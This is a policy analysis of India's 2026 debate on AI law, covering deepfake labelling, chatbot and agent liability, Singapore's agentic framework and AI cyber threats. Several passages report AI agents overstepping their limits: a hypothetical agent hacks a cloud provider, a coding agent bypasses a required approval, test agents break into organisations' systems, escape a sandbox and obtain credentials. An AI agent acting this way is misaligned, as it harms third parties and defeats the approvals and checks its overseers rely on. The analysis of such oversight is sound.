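MeitY's October draft required a label to cover at least 10 per cent of the visual display or, for audio, to run through the first 10 per cent of the recording. A 20-minute audio drama with cloned voices would have begun with a two-minute warning. The ministry dropped the proportions from the final rules, which left platforms free to design sensible labels but also to make them brief.

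A continuous label would be little work for platforms, since software can add it automatically, and it would help people who start watching halfway through. But people can crop out a small label in the corner. Feature films with realistic effects may well count as synthetic, and a large label would spoil them. As an exception, films could reasonably be allowed to disclose the effects in the opening credits instead.

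Even a perfect label would have a limited effect. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime, and many still relied on it when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines had warnings, readers were more likely to believe false headlines without one. Headlines are not videos, but the same thing could easily happen once Indian viewers expect AI-made videos to have a label, which would make the fraudster's fake doctor more convincing.

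### Asking permission

The ministry was also considering a consent rule in July. At present, a video breaks the rules if it deceives people, violates another law or lacks a label. Under a consent rule, it would also matter whether the person shown had agreed.

The difference is clearest when nobody is deceived. A shop could advertise with a clone of a local singer's voice and comply with the February rules by labelling it as AI-generated. The singer could still sue, and courts have protected famous people in similar cases. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred the unauthorised commercial use of the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including with AI. A year later the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh from voice-cloning tools. These orders relied heavily on the commercial value of the men's fame. A statute could give the same protection to someone who isn't famous,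 such as a schoolteacher, and let her enforce it against the person who made the deepfake. The IT Rules could not do that, because they impose duties on intermediaries.

Deepfakes would still need labels even if the law required consent. Before the Delhi election of 2020, the Bharatiya Janata Party circulated a video in which Manoj Tiwari, one of its politicians, appeared to speak Haryanvi, though he had recorded the original in another language. He had agreed to the video, but voters did not know that software had altered it. Parliament would also have to decide whether families could consent on behalf of the dead, and for how long after a death consent would be required. In 2024 the DMK, then the ruling party in Tamil Nadu, used AI-made video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018.

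Satire is the most difficult problem. A comedian who makes a clearly labelled video of a minister singing about potholes is unlikely to get the minister's permission. Without an exception, the minister could have the video removed even if it fooled nobody. Gadkari would have had a much easier case against the deepfakes, because he could have won without showing that the allegations were false. Journalists would also have difficulty, because a broadcaster that exposes a fake usually has to show part of it, and the politician in it might refuse permission.

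Other laws offer models for an exception. The Danish government's 2025 proposal to give people rights over AI imitations of themselves exempted satire and parody. In Kapoor's case, the Delhi High Court recognised that satire, criticism and news about famous people can be legitimate. Indian copyright law already allows fair dealing for criticism and reporting on current events.

But an exception depends on the moderator who applies it, and a moderator with two hours to judge a joke will usually delete it. If a video is clearly labelled and concerns a public figure's conduct in office, the law could let the platform leave it up until a court decides. Sexual images and advertisements should not get the same delay, because nobody needs to use another person's face in either without asking.

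## Chatbots and agents: who is liable?

The deepfake rules assume that one person makes a video and a platform hosts it. Chatbots don't fit that division, because the company's own model writes the answers. Vision IAS cites this "editorial nature" as a reason the liability of AI models is hard to settle. AI agents add another difficulty because they can also act on their mistakes.

### An invented conviction

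Suppose a landlord in Jaipur asks a chatbot whether a prospective tenant is trustworthy. The chatbot replies, falsely, that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The landlord turns her away. She finds out why and sues the company that runs the chatbot, and the company claims safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act.

Section 79 covers only third-party information, so the company must show that the sentence about the conviction came from somebody else. It could point to the landlord, who typed the question, or to the web pages used to train the model. Neither argument is strong, because the landlord did not mention a conviction and, if the model made the claim up, no web page contains it. The company would have a better case if the chatbot had searched the web and quoted a newspaper's mistake with a link, because a third party would have written the words.

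The company must also meet one of two conditions. The first is that it only provides access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, which describes an internet provider much better than a chatbot. The second is that it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or modify the information. The chatbot arguably doesn't start the transmission, since it replies only when the landlord asks, and it doesn't choose the recipient, since the reply goes to whoever asked. But the company would very probably fail the last requirement, because a language model selects every word of its answer.

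The due diligence condition is easier to meet, because the company can publish its terms, appoint a grievance officer and answer complaints on time. The company did not conspire with anyone or encourage a crime, either of which would also have disqualified it from the exemption.

The duty to remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice is hard to apply to chatbots. A video site can delete a file, but the false sentence about the accountant may exist only in the landlord's chat history, and the model could produce it again in different words. The company can block all answers about the accountant, but this may also hide true information about her and about other people with the same name.

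Even without safe harbour, the company is liable only if the accountant proves defamation. In a civil case she must show that the statement harmed her reputation and reached someone else, and the landlord's screenshot would help her do both. If she had found the claim by asking the chatbot about herself, she might have been the only person to read it. A criminal case would be much harder, because the offence depends on what the accused intended, knew or had reason to believe, and no employee saw the sentence before the landlord did.

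### Tewari's question

According to Outlook India, Manish Tewari, the MP for Chandigarh, asked in the Lok Sabha during the 2026 Monsoon Session whether chatbots and other generative AI tools qualify as intermediaries. He also asked whether the government would write separate rules for platforms that host other people's data and for those that create original material.

Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied in writing that the status of an AI system depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. On separate rules, he said only that officials were consulting stakeholders and that any new law would follow the normal legislative process.

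There is a good legal argument for his answer. The IT Act defines an intermediary in relation to "any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for one piece of content and not for another. X is an intermediary when it carries a user's post, but its claim to be one is much weaker when its chatbot Grok writes the post. In a single conversation, a chatbot company may store a user's document, link to a news site and write a summary. If Parliament gave every chatbot the same status, that status would be wrong for some of these functions, and new products would soon make the definition outdated.

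But with this answer, the accountant must pay for a lawsuit to find out whether section 79 defeats her claim, and a startup cannot tell how much to set aside for such claims. Companies will also describe their products in whatever way suits them. According to Mondaq, xAI defended its chatbot Grok as a neutral tool and put the responsibility on users. Mondaq rejects this because the company's choices about training data, design and safeguards also shape what Grok produces. That seems right, although a user who deliberately asks for something unlawful should share the blame.

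Ministers have at times treated chatbots as intermediaries. In late 2023 Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, told an X user that people aggrieved by an answer from Google's Bard could go to the police and that section 79 would not protect the platform, Lokmat Times reported. When Bard's successor, Gemini, gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that Chandrasekhar considered biased, he called it a direct violation of the intermediary rules, according to Kashmir Reader. Those rules apply only to intermediaries, so he was assuming that Gemini was one.

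### The Calcutta ruling

The closest thing to an Indian ruling on the question came from the Calcutta High Court on 20 May 2026. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, had asked the court to make ChatGPT display links to its site. OpenAI had withheld the links because the US Trade Representative had listed IndiaMart among markets associated with counterfeiting and piracy. IndiaMart objected that the list had no legal force in India and that ChatGPT still linked to other marketplaces on it, including Shopee and Taobao.

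CyberPeace's *Who Owns Visibility in the AI Era?* sets out both sides' arguments, which reverse the usual positions. IndiaMart said ChatGPT was an intermediary, so it had to follow the IT Rules, which IndiaMart read as forbidding discrimination between platforms. OpenAI said ChatGPT was closer to an "originator", the Act's term for someone who generates or sends an electronic message. An originator cannot claim safe harbour, but it does not have an intermediary's duties. In this case, those duties threatened OpenAI more than the loss of safe harbour did. If the accountant sued OpenAI, safe harbour would matter more, and her lawyer could quote what the company had told the court in Calcutta.

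Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order the links, finding that IndiaMart had no legal right to appear in ChatGPT's answers. He also took the preliminary view that ChatGPT was an originator. He reasoned that a search engine works like a directory, while ChatGPT generates new material and is "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary". The law firm JSA's note *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) stresses that he left the final decision for trial, after technical and expert evidence, and calls the order an early signal.

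The order is weaker evidence than its reasoning suggests. The judge was deciding an application for interim relief, nobody complained of a false statement, and he could probably have decided the application just by finding that there was no right to a link. Courts in other states do not have to follow the order. Still, his reading fits the wording of section 79 well, and a company planning to rely on safe harbour for text its own model generates has reason to worry.

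MeitY also has reason to worry about the labelling duties it introduced in February, which bind intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic media. The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries, so the operator of an image generator could argue that it is the originator of its images and therefore not an intermediary bound by those duties. If a court agreed, the rules would apply to the site that carries a deepfake but not to the service that made it.

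The judge called for "legislative intervention (not only through Government Advisories)" to divide liability between developers and users according to how much control each has over the system. That was a more specific reason for legislation than any Krishnan gave reporters on 3 July.

### An agent pays the wrong man

A chatbot's false statement usually does harm only if somebody believes it, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Suppose a retired teacher in Mysuru subscribes to an agent that pays bills from his bank account. He tells it to pay his plumber, Suresh Kumar, 4,000 rupees, and to check with him before paying anyone an unusual amount. Although nobody has hacked it, the agent picks a different Suresh Kumar from his past payees and sends that man 40,000 rupees.

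The teacher's strongest claim under contract law is against the man who received the money. Section 72 of the Indian Contract Act, 1872 requires anyone paid by mistake to return the money, and a program's mistake should count as much as a person's. But this Kumar may have spent the money or disappeared, and the teacher still owes the plumber 4,000 rupees.

The company that sells the agent probably has terms that warn that agents make mistakes and make the customer responsible for them. Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* says that Indian startups rely heavily on such terms, but a disclaimer may not protect a company that lacked reasonable safeguards. Consumer commissions can also declare unfair terms void. The teacher has no contract with the developer of the underlying model, so he cannot enforce any promise the developer made to the company.

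He also cannot sue the AI agent. Software cannot be an agent under the Contract Act because the Act defines an agent as a "person". Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law* instead argues that software is excluded because agents must be adults of sound mind. But section 184 lets even a child act as an agent in dealings with outsiders, though the child is not liable to the principal for mistakes. Rajat Sethi and Deborshi Barat, two lawyers writing for Chambers, suggest that courts could still borrow from agency law and hold users responsible for what a system does within the authority they gave it. The important question for the teacher would then be whether 40,000 rupees was within that authority.

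The IT Act could make his position worse. Under section 11, a message counts as a person's own if it comes from a system programmed on that person's behalf to operate automatically. His bank could therefore argue that the payment order was his. The Act's penalties for interfering with a computer mostly apply to people who act without permission, and he gave the agent access to his account.

His best claim against the company is probably under consumer law. He pays for the service and uses it at home, so he can complain to a consumer commission that the service was deficient because the agent ignored his instructions. Mondaq suggests that courts may increasingly treat autonomous decision-making systems as products, which would allow strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. That would not help him much, because product liability claims under the Consumer Protection Act do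 not cover economic loss. The Act also excludes free services, so his claim would be weaker if he had not paid for the agent.

### Fault and foreseeability

A claim in negligence would be harder. The teacher would have to show that a company owed him a duty of care and that its carelessness caused him a foreseeable kind of loss. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, which contributed to IndiaMart's defeat. That reluctance would matter most if he sued the model's developer, which never dealt with him.

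Fault is difficult to prove because several companies were involved in the payment. The model may have misread the name, the payment tool may have listed the two men confusingly, or the company may have failed to test the agent with similar names. That company could also argue that "unusual amounts" was a vague instruction. The teacher has a bank statement but not the logs or the code, which the companies hold. Any reasoning the model wrote out before it paid may not reflect how it reached its decision.

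Even with all the records, a court would have to decide how careful the company should have been. IMA India points out that Indian businesses expect to answer for failures in consumer-facing AI, but do not know how much control a regulator or court will later consider sufficient. Fault is even less clear in an example from Legal60, where a company asks an agent to manage its advertising budget, and the agent decides that none of the campaigns works and cancels them all. That may be disastrous, but the agent arguably stayed within its instructions.

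Foreseeability is less of a problem for the teacher, since anyone who sells a payment agent can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong person. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought together more than 20 people from the country's legal community to discuss such cases. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), explains that negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. For example, the owner of a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other accounts, but can expect it to lose money.

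The group's own hypothetical is much harder. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight and to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. The file with her details is on a cloud service that is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it breaks into the cloud company's servers. This disrupts the service and exposes other customers' files, some of which criminals use for identity theft.

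Alice gave a sensible instruction, the cloud company had ordinary security, and the agent's maker may have tested it properly. The victims have no contract with the maker, and a court might refuse to find that the maker owed a duty to everyone its product could reach. Some members of the group replied that developers know agents behave unpredictably, so they can foresee this kind of harm. That argument is attractive, but it could make every developer liable for every kind of loss. If a court rejects it and everyone took reasonable care, the victims bear their own losses.

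Agents can also make bad deals, and a court may then have to decide whose knowledge of the mistake matters. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical failure led two trading programs in Singapore to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the programmer for the side that profited had not known of any mistake when he wrote the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. The majority's test works poorly for an AI agent, which may make a choice its programmer never considered. Indian judges are free to follow the dissent, but businesses would then be less certain which deals were final.

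### Singapore's limits on autonomy

In July, Indian officials were reportedly considering how independently AI agents may act and looking to Singapore for a model. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched its framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as guidance for organisations. The framework is not a statute and sets no penalties.

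IMDA's updated *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do and what they are responsible for. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (the systems it can reach and what it can do there) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself). An agent that can read a bank statement but not move money has a small action-space, even if it plans its work freely.

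The framework describes four levels of human involvement, which would have made a large difference to the teacher.

| Level | When a person approves | Effect on the 40,000-rupee payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | The teacher sees it before the money leaves |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment | The teacher sees it before the money leaves |
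| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount | The teacher sees it only if the limit is below 40,000 rupees |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the work later | The teacher learns of it from his bank statement |

Requiring more approvals does not always make agents safer. A customer who must approve thirty payments a week will soon stop reading the requests. The framework advises organisations to monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. It also recognises that people cannot supervise every action of agents working at scale. A law requiring approval for every action would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

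A limit written only in the agent's prompt is also a weak safeguard, because the agent may find a way around it. The liability group heard of a real coding agent that needed the head of engineering's permission to release a fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the requirement. If the bank itself had refused any payment above 10,000 rupees without the customer's code, it would have stopped the teacher's agent whatever the agent decided. The RBI could require banks to apply such a limit under its existing powers.

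Singapore is a less useful model for liability. At the launch, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, though consumer law still applied, according to The Business Times. IMDA's paper on legal responsibility makes no specific policy recommendations. Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, with some adaptation, but that claimants would face serious practical difficulties. India shares much of this common law, so the group's view is a reason to hesitate before replacing it.

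### What an agent remembers

The ministry was also considering whether an agent may keep and reuse data after it finishes a task. Anantam IAS warns that an agent could store passwords, health details or work files and use them in a different context. An agent that booked a cancer scan, for example, should not mention the scan while comparing insurance policies.

The data protection Act will cover much of this once it is fully in force. It ties consent to a specified purpose and generally requires companies to erase personal data when that purpose ends. It does not protect business secrets that contain no personal data, or personal details that people have made public themselves. A company could also describe its purpose so broadly that almost any reuse fits. The ministry could ask Parliament to tighten the Act on these points, so the case for a separate statute on agents' memory is weak.

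A strict duty to forget would also make liability harder to establish. If the teacher's agent erased everything after each task, it would erase the best evidence of why it paid the wrong man. The law should therefore distinguish between the memory an agent uses for later tasks and a secure log a company keeps for disputes. The agent should not be able to access the log, and the company should delete it after a fixed period.

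### Two drafts on liability

The ministry asked two private-sector legal experts for separate liability frameworks, and neither draft is known to be public. Their main choice is probably between fault-based and strict liability, a choice IMDA's group also debated.

Strict liability would help the cloud company and its customers in Alice's case, because they could claim from one company, such as the agent's maker, without having to work out which part of the system failed. That company would then recover a share from the model's developer or anyone else responsible. But the maker could face enormous claims for conduct it had tried to prevent, and a small Indian startup might be unable to pay them. Insurance may not solve this. Sethi and Barat cite reports that insurers increasingly want to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Some of the group also feared that careful companies would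 pay as much as careless ones and that users would take more risks.

The group discussed several compromises. A law could cap damages, apply strict liability only to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, or presume that a company was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care. The last option suits the teacher's case best. The company has the logs and knows how it tested the agent, so it should have to explain the payment.

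Manish Mohta, founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties". That is fair between companies but could make it hard for victims to recover their losses. If four companies were each liable for only a quarter of the teacher's loss, he might have to pursue all four for 10,000 rupees each. The law could let him recover the full amount from the company he paid and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

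### Amendments or a new Act?

Parliament could settle the status of chatbots with a short amendment to the IT Act. The amendment could provide that section 79 does not protect words composed by a service's own model, but still protects material the service only stores or carries for users. It should also state that services generating synthetic media must follow the labelling rules, whether or not they are intermediaries. MeitY cannot safely make these changes through rules.

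Amendments could also deal with most of the teacher's problem. The Consumer Protection Act could presume fault when a paid agent disregards a customer's instructions and the company cannot produce adequate logs, and the RBI could set payment limits. These changes would use existing tribunals and an existing regulator. Ordinary businesses could still divide risks by contract, which JSA's *Legal Checkpoints for AI Agents Now Mission Critical, Say Experts* (2026) describes as one of the main ways companies now manage them.

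Alice's case is a better argument for a separate Act. The cloud company's customers bought nothing from the agent's maker, so consumer law gives them no obvious claim against it, and the same agent might harm organisations in different sectors, such as a bank and a hospital. One statute could require makers of powerful agents to keep logs, disclose them to victims and compensate outsiders for defined kinds of harm. Parliament could instead put these duties in a new part of the IT Act, but they concern damage done by software, which has little to do with that Act's treatment of intermediaries. Since even Singapore's specialists disagree about strict liability, Parliament could begin with the duties on logs and disclosure, because victims would need the logs whether or not liability is strict.

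## Cyber threats: what could a new law add?

For most of 2026, Indian officials were more worried about people who would use AI to break into systems on purpose than about cases like Alice's, where nobody wanted a break-in. Kumar reported that Krishnan's remarks of 3 July about existing rules applied to cybersecurity as well as AI.

He described the threats ten days later, when he released a report on digital risks to the financial sector. The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026) reports that he spoke of criminals who target individuals, gangs that lock an organisation's data and demand a ransom, and cyber warfare, which can weaken a government or damage the systems a country runs on. AI makes more sophisticated attacks possible, he said, but it also helps defenders spot them and react sooner. All of these threats are older than the current AI models, but a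 change in April had alarmed the government.

### The model behind the alarm

That month the American company Anthropic said the cyber capabilities of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it too dangerous to release publicly. According to *The Making of a Mythos*, an analysis by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, the model had found previously undetected flaws in major operating systems. Criminals can exploit such flaws if they learn of them before the software company can repair them.

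Vaishnaw's concerns are clearest from a meeting with banks that he and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, chaired in April. The meeting was about how the latest AI models could be used to exploit software flaws, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented and told banks to hire the best security specialists available, report suspicious activity immediately and set up a way to share intelligence in real time.

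The two men were therefore probably referring to Mythos and similar models when they spoke of new cyber risks that summer. Neither explained why those risks required a new law.

### What officials did without one

The government and the RBI responded within days, using powers they already had.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who it is for | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | CERT-In advisory on frontier AI | Organisations, small businesses and individuals | No |
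| 27 April and 1 June | RBI advisories on AI-accelerated threats | Banks, then payment operators | Advisory in form, but the RBI supervises the recipients |
| 25 May | CERT-In blueprint on AI-assisted attacks | Organisations generally | No |
| 31 July | RBI cybersecurity Directions | Commercial banks, except small finance and payments banks | Yes |
| 15 October | CERT-In advisory on AI agents | Organisations generally | No |

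CERT-In warned in its April advisory that attackers could now work with unprecedented speed, scale and autonomy, according to Free Press Journal's *CERT-In flags high-risk AI threats reshaping cybersecurity landscape*. The agency asked organisations to prepare for several attacks at once. Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) acknowledges that the advisory has less legal force than a CERT-In direction, but says the agency has previously required organisations to show that they followed relevant advisories. The law firm has some interest in telling clients to take an advisory seriously, but a company that ignored this one would find it harder to argue after a breach that it had taken reasonable care.

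CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) contains the most demanding advice. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an organisation's most important internet-facing systems, CERT-In advises the organisation to repair it, reduce the risk or take the system offline within 12 hours "where feasible". It suggests limits of one to five days for other serious flaws. CERT-In sensibly calls these times indicative. A bank with engineers on duty all night might manage 12 hours, but a small hospital that rushed to install an untested repair could lose its patient records system for a day. If Parliament wrote the same deadlines into an Act, it would punish some organisations for taking the time to test repairs.

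Banks have received the most specific instructions. According to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), the RBI's advice includes treating any AI agent with access to a bank's systems as a privileged user. The bank should give the agent only the access its task needs, require approval for some actions and log everything it does. In July the RBI followed with binding cybersecurity rules, which the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, called timely and necessary (DSCI, 2026). The rules run to 233 paragraphs and replace the RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework, according to FinBox Research's *RBI Cybersecurity Framework 2026*.

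Officials also began looking for flaws themselves, and this work did not need a new Act. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in May that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies testing their software, and that Infosys wanted to prepare fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking system.

### What the IT Act already covers

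Under section 66 of the IT Act, anyone who dishonestly or fraudulently breaks into a computer can go to prison for up to three years. The maximum is ten years for breaking into a protected system, such as a designated control system for a power grid, and life for cyber terrorism. These offences apply whether or not the intruder used AI. Section 75 extends these offences to people abroad who attack computers in India, although the police must still identify them and persuade another country to hand them over.

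Under section 70B, CERT-In can demand information from service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and "any other person", and give them directions. Anyone who disobeys risks up to a year in prison, a fine or both. In 2023 Parliament raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million.

CERT-In used this power in April 2022 to issue the Directions that still govern incident reporting. Companies and public bodies must report 20 kinds of incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. They must also keep system logs for a rolling 180 days and give them to CERT-In when it asks. VPN providers have further duties.

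The 20 kinds of incident include attacks on AI systems and unauthorised access to any computer system, whether by a person or an AI agent. Narayanan and colleagues confirm that the six-hour limit can apply to AI-related incidents and add that AI systems in critical sectors face mandatory audits. CERT-In repeated the six-hour rule in its May blueprint, and the July rules also require commercial banks to report to the RBI within six hours.

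The offences and reporting duties therefore have no obvious gap for attacks that use AI. The weakness in the reporting duties is that an organisation cannot report a break-in it has not noticed.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

In an alert of 15 October, published in its *Advisories*, CERT-In said that several AI developers had reported break-ins by their own models. During research and evaluation on the internet, the models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations had detected the access, which the developers found when they reviewed their own tests.

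CERT-In also described a campaign in which criminals used freely available AI agent tools to attack Indian targets for money. The tools cut the time between entry and damage from days to a few hours. Some victims who only partly repaired their systems suffered a larger attack within days. In all the recent incidents involving agents, however, the attackers exploited conventional weaknesses, such as exposed login details.

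Suppose a chain of diagnostic laboratories in Coimbatore has left such details exposed. In March an American developer's AI agent uses them during a test and reads 5,000 patients' records. The developer discovers this in October and tells CERT-In, which tells the chain.

Section 66 probably doesn't apply, because nobody acted dishonestly. The chain could seek compensation under section 43, which does not require dishonesty, but it would have to show that the developer was responsible for the agent's actions. The chain's six hours to report the breach began only when CERT-In contacted it in October. By then it may have deleted its March logs, which it had to keep for only 180 days. Once the data protection Act is fully in force, the chain will have to notify the patients, but only after it learns of the breach.

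The developer was the only company that could have shortened that delay. The 2022 Directions may already have required it to report, because they require companies to report incidents they notice, not just those on their own systems. But CERT-In called the disclosures "voluntary", so either it reads the Directions more narrowly or it has not tried to enforce them against foreign developers.

A statute could remove the doubt by requiring a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system to tell CERT-In and the owner within a fixed time, and to preserve its own records. This would be the most useful addition a new law could make on cyber risk, because the victims in these cases had no other way to find out. CERT-In could impose part of the duty now by issuing a new direction, but the fine for breaking it, 10 million rupees, is trivial for a large AI company. A court might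 also doubt that CERT-In's power to respond to incidents lets it regulate how developers test their models.

A fine for every reported incident would favor careless developers, because a developer that reviews its tests thoroughly will find more break-ins than one that barely looks. It would make more sense for Parliament to punish concealment and late reporting, and to require developers to monitor what their agents do during tests.

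### How common are AI attacks?

Supporters of a new law are most likely to cite a figure from IBM's 2026 report on data breaches. According to Nadkarni, the report classified 26 per cent of malicious breaches in India as "AI-generated". That figure excludes breaches caused by mistakes or faulty equipment, so it is not AI's share of all breaches.

Nadkarni repeats IBM's label "AI-generated" but does not say how IBM decides when it applies. It could mean that a criminal used a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, or that an agent carried out the whole attack. These would call for very different laws. Earlier editions of IBM's report relied on interviews with organisations that had suffered breaches, and a victim often cannot tell what tools an attacker used. Such interviews also leave out organisations that never discover they were breached, and CERT-In's October alert shows that such organisations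 exist. The true share could be well above or below 26 per cent.

IBM also put the average cost of a breach in India at a record 255 million rupees, up 15.9 per cent in a year. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security averaged 213 million rupees, against 316 million for those that used none. IBM sells security products of this kind, so the comparison helps its business. Organisations that buy them may also have larger security teams and better backups, which would explain part of the difference. The figures are a reason to take cyber risk seriously, but they are poor evidence that Indian law has failed.

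### When another government controls access

In July Krishnan cited American limits on frontier models as evidence that even the loudest opponent of AI regulation had changed its position. He did not name a measure, but he was most likely referring to an order the US Commerce Department issued in June.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not limit Fable 5 to American citizens, so it shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on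 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

The specific controls had therefore ended more than two weeks before Krishnan's comment about American regulation. He was right that American thinking had changed, but an export control is a weak precedent for the law India was considering. It keeps a technology from foreigners but does not make the developer test a model, report incidents or compensate victims. It can also leave other countries less safe. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also shut out cyber defenders working for America's international partners.

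The order showed how quickly India could lose a tool it depended on. An Indian bank that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost access for at least 18 days because of a decision in which India had no say. No Indian law could have forced Anthropic to keep the service running, but Indian regulators can make important organisations prepare for such a loss. The RBI's advisories already ask banks to arrange fallbacks for AI systems, and CERT-In recommends contingency plans for critical AI suppliers. A law could make similar plans compulsory for hospitals and power companies, though some critical-sector regulators could do so sooner.

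Krishnan's own answer was to build more at home, and he said on 13 July that India had "no other option". By late July the government had approved 9.3 million hours of computing on AI chips for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni. For comparison, Meta used about 31 million such hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024. India will depend on foreign frontier models for some time.

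The government was also negotiating for access to Mythos. Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats* reported in June that Anthropic had expanded access to the model to more than 15 countries, including India. CERT-In still did not have it in mid-July. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) describes a "war room" where the agency was using other models to find and repair flaws as a dry run. Officials estimated that these models had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, but the report does not explain how they measured this. A model with 65 per cent of the capability might miss far more than 35 per cent of the most serious flaws, because those tend to be the hardest to find.

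CERT-In finally gained access to Claude Mythos by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The access came through negotiation, and a statute could not have secured it. Ministry sources said CERT-In would start slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

### Should India test models before release?

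Reports of misbehaving AI agents had already led to debate about binding oversight. In one incident, agents escaped their test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Business Standard also reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models that month, including acquiring credentials without authorisation.

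Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told the newspaper that high-risk and frontier AI needed an independent regulator "with actual teeth". He said the regulator should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay an unsafe release, while lower-risk uses could remain under voluntary standards. Padmanabhuni specialises in AI testing, a field that would gain business from such a law.

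The IndiaAI Safety Institute has none of those powers. The government set it up under the IndiaAI Mission to carry out research and develop tests, standards and risk assessment methods. No Act of Parliament established it, so it can ask a developer for a model but cannot compel the developer to provide it. CERT-In can at least demand information under section 70B. If Parliament wanted compulsory tests, it would have to give the institute a basis in statute or assign the job to another body.

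Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, opposed a blanket law. He said India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", so rules for the models themselves should stay voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale or a system deployed in India causes widespread harm. He argued that binding rules should apply to uses such as hiring, credit and public services.

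His division would spare startups a lot of paperwork, but CERT-In's alert three weeks later exposed a problem with it. No Indian company had deployed the agents that read those records, and the developers were still testing them. Rules for Indian deployers would therefore not have applied to anyone involved, though a rule on how developers conduct their tests would have covered this case.

The power to delay a release is harder to defend. It would give Padmanabhuni's regulator control over companies that want Indian customers, but almost none over attackers. If India kept a model off its own market, criminals elsewhere could still use it against Indian banks, and the banks would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Criminals can also use models that anyone may download, which no regulator can recall.

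Compulsory testing is more useful where Indian conditions differ from what a foreign developer would normally check. Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament in July that AI could help attackers deceive people convincingly in many languages, according to ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). A developer may have made sure that its model refuses to write a fake bank message in English, but not checked whether it also refuses in Tamil or Bengali. An Indian tester could find that weakness, and the developer could then fix it for all users.

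Somebody would have to carry out these tests and understand the results. Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe disagreed about regulation, but both wanted more independent testing. Prasada reported that 1,470 people from 345 organisations had taken part in cybersecurity exercises, and that the government had created a certificate in AI security for professionals, a modest start for a country of India's size. Parliament can pay for more specialists through the budget, without an AI Act, and Krishnan had asked for more money for cybersecurity in his prepared speech on 3 July. If a law demanded tests before India had enough people to judge them, developers would submit reports that nobody could properly check.

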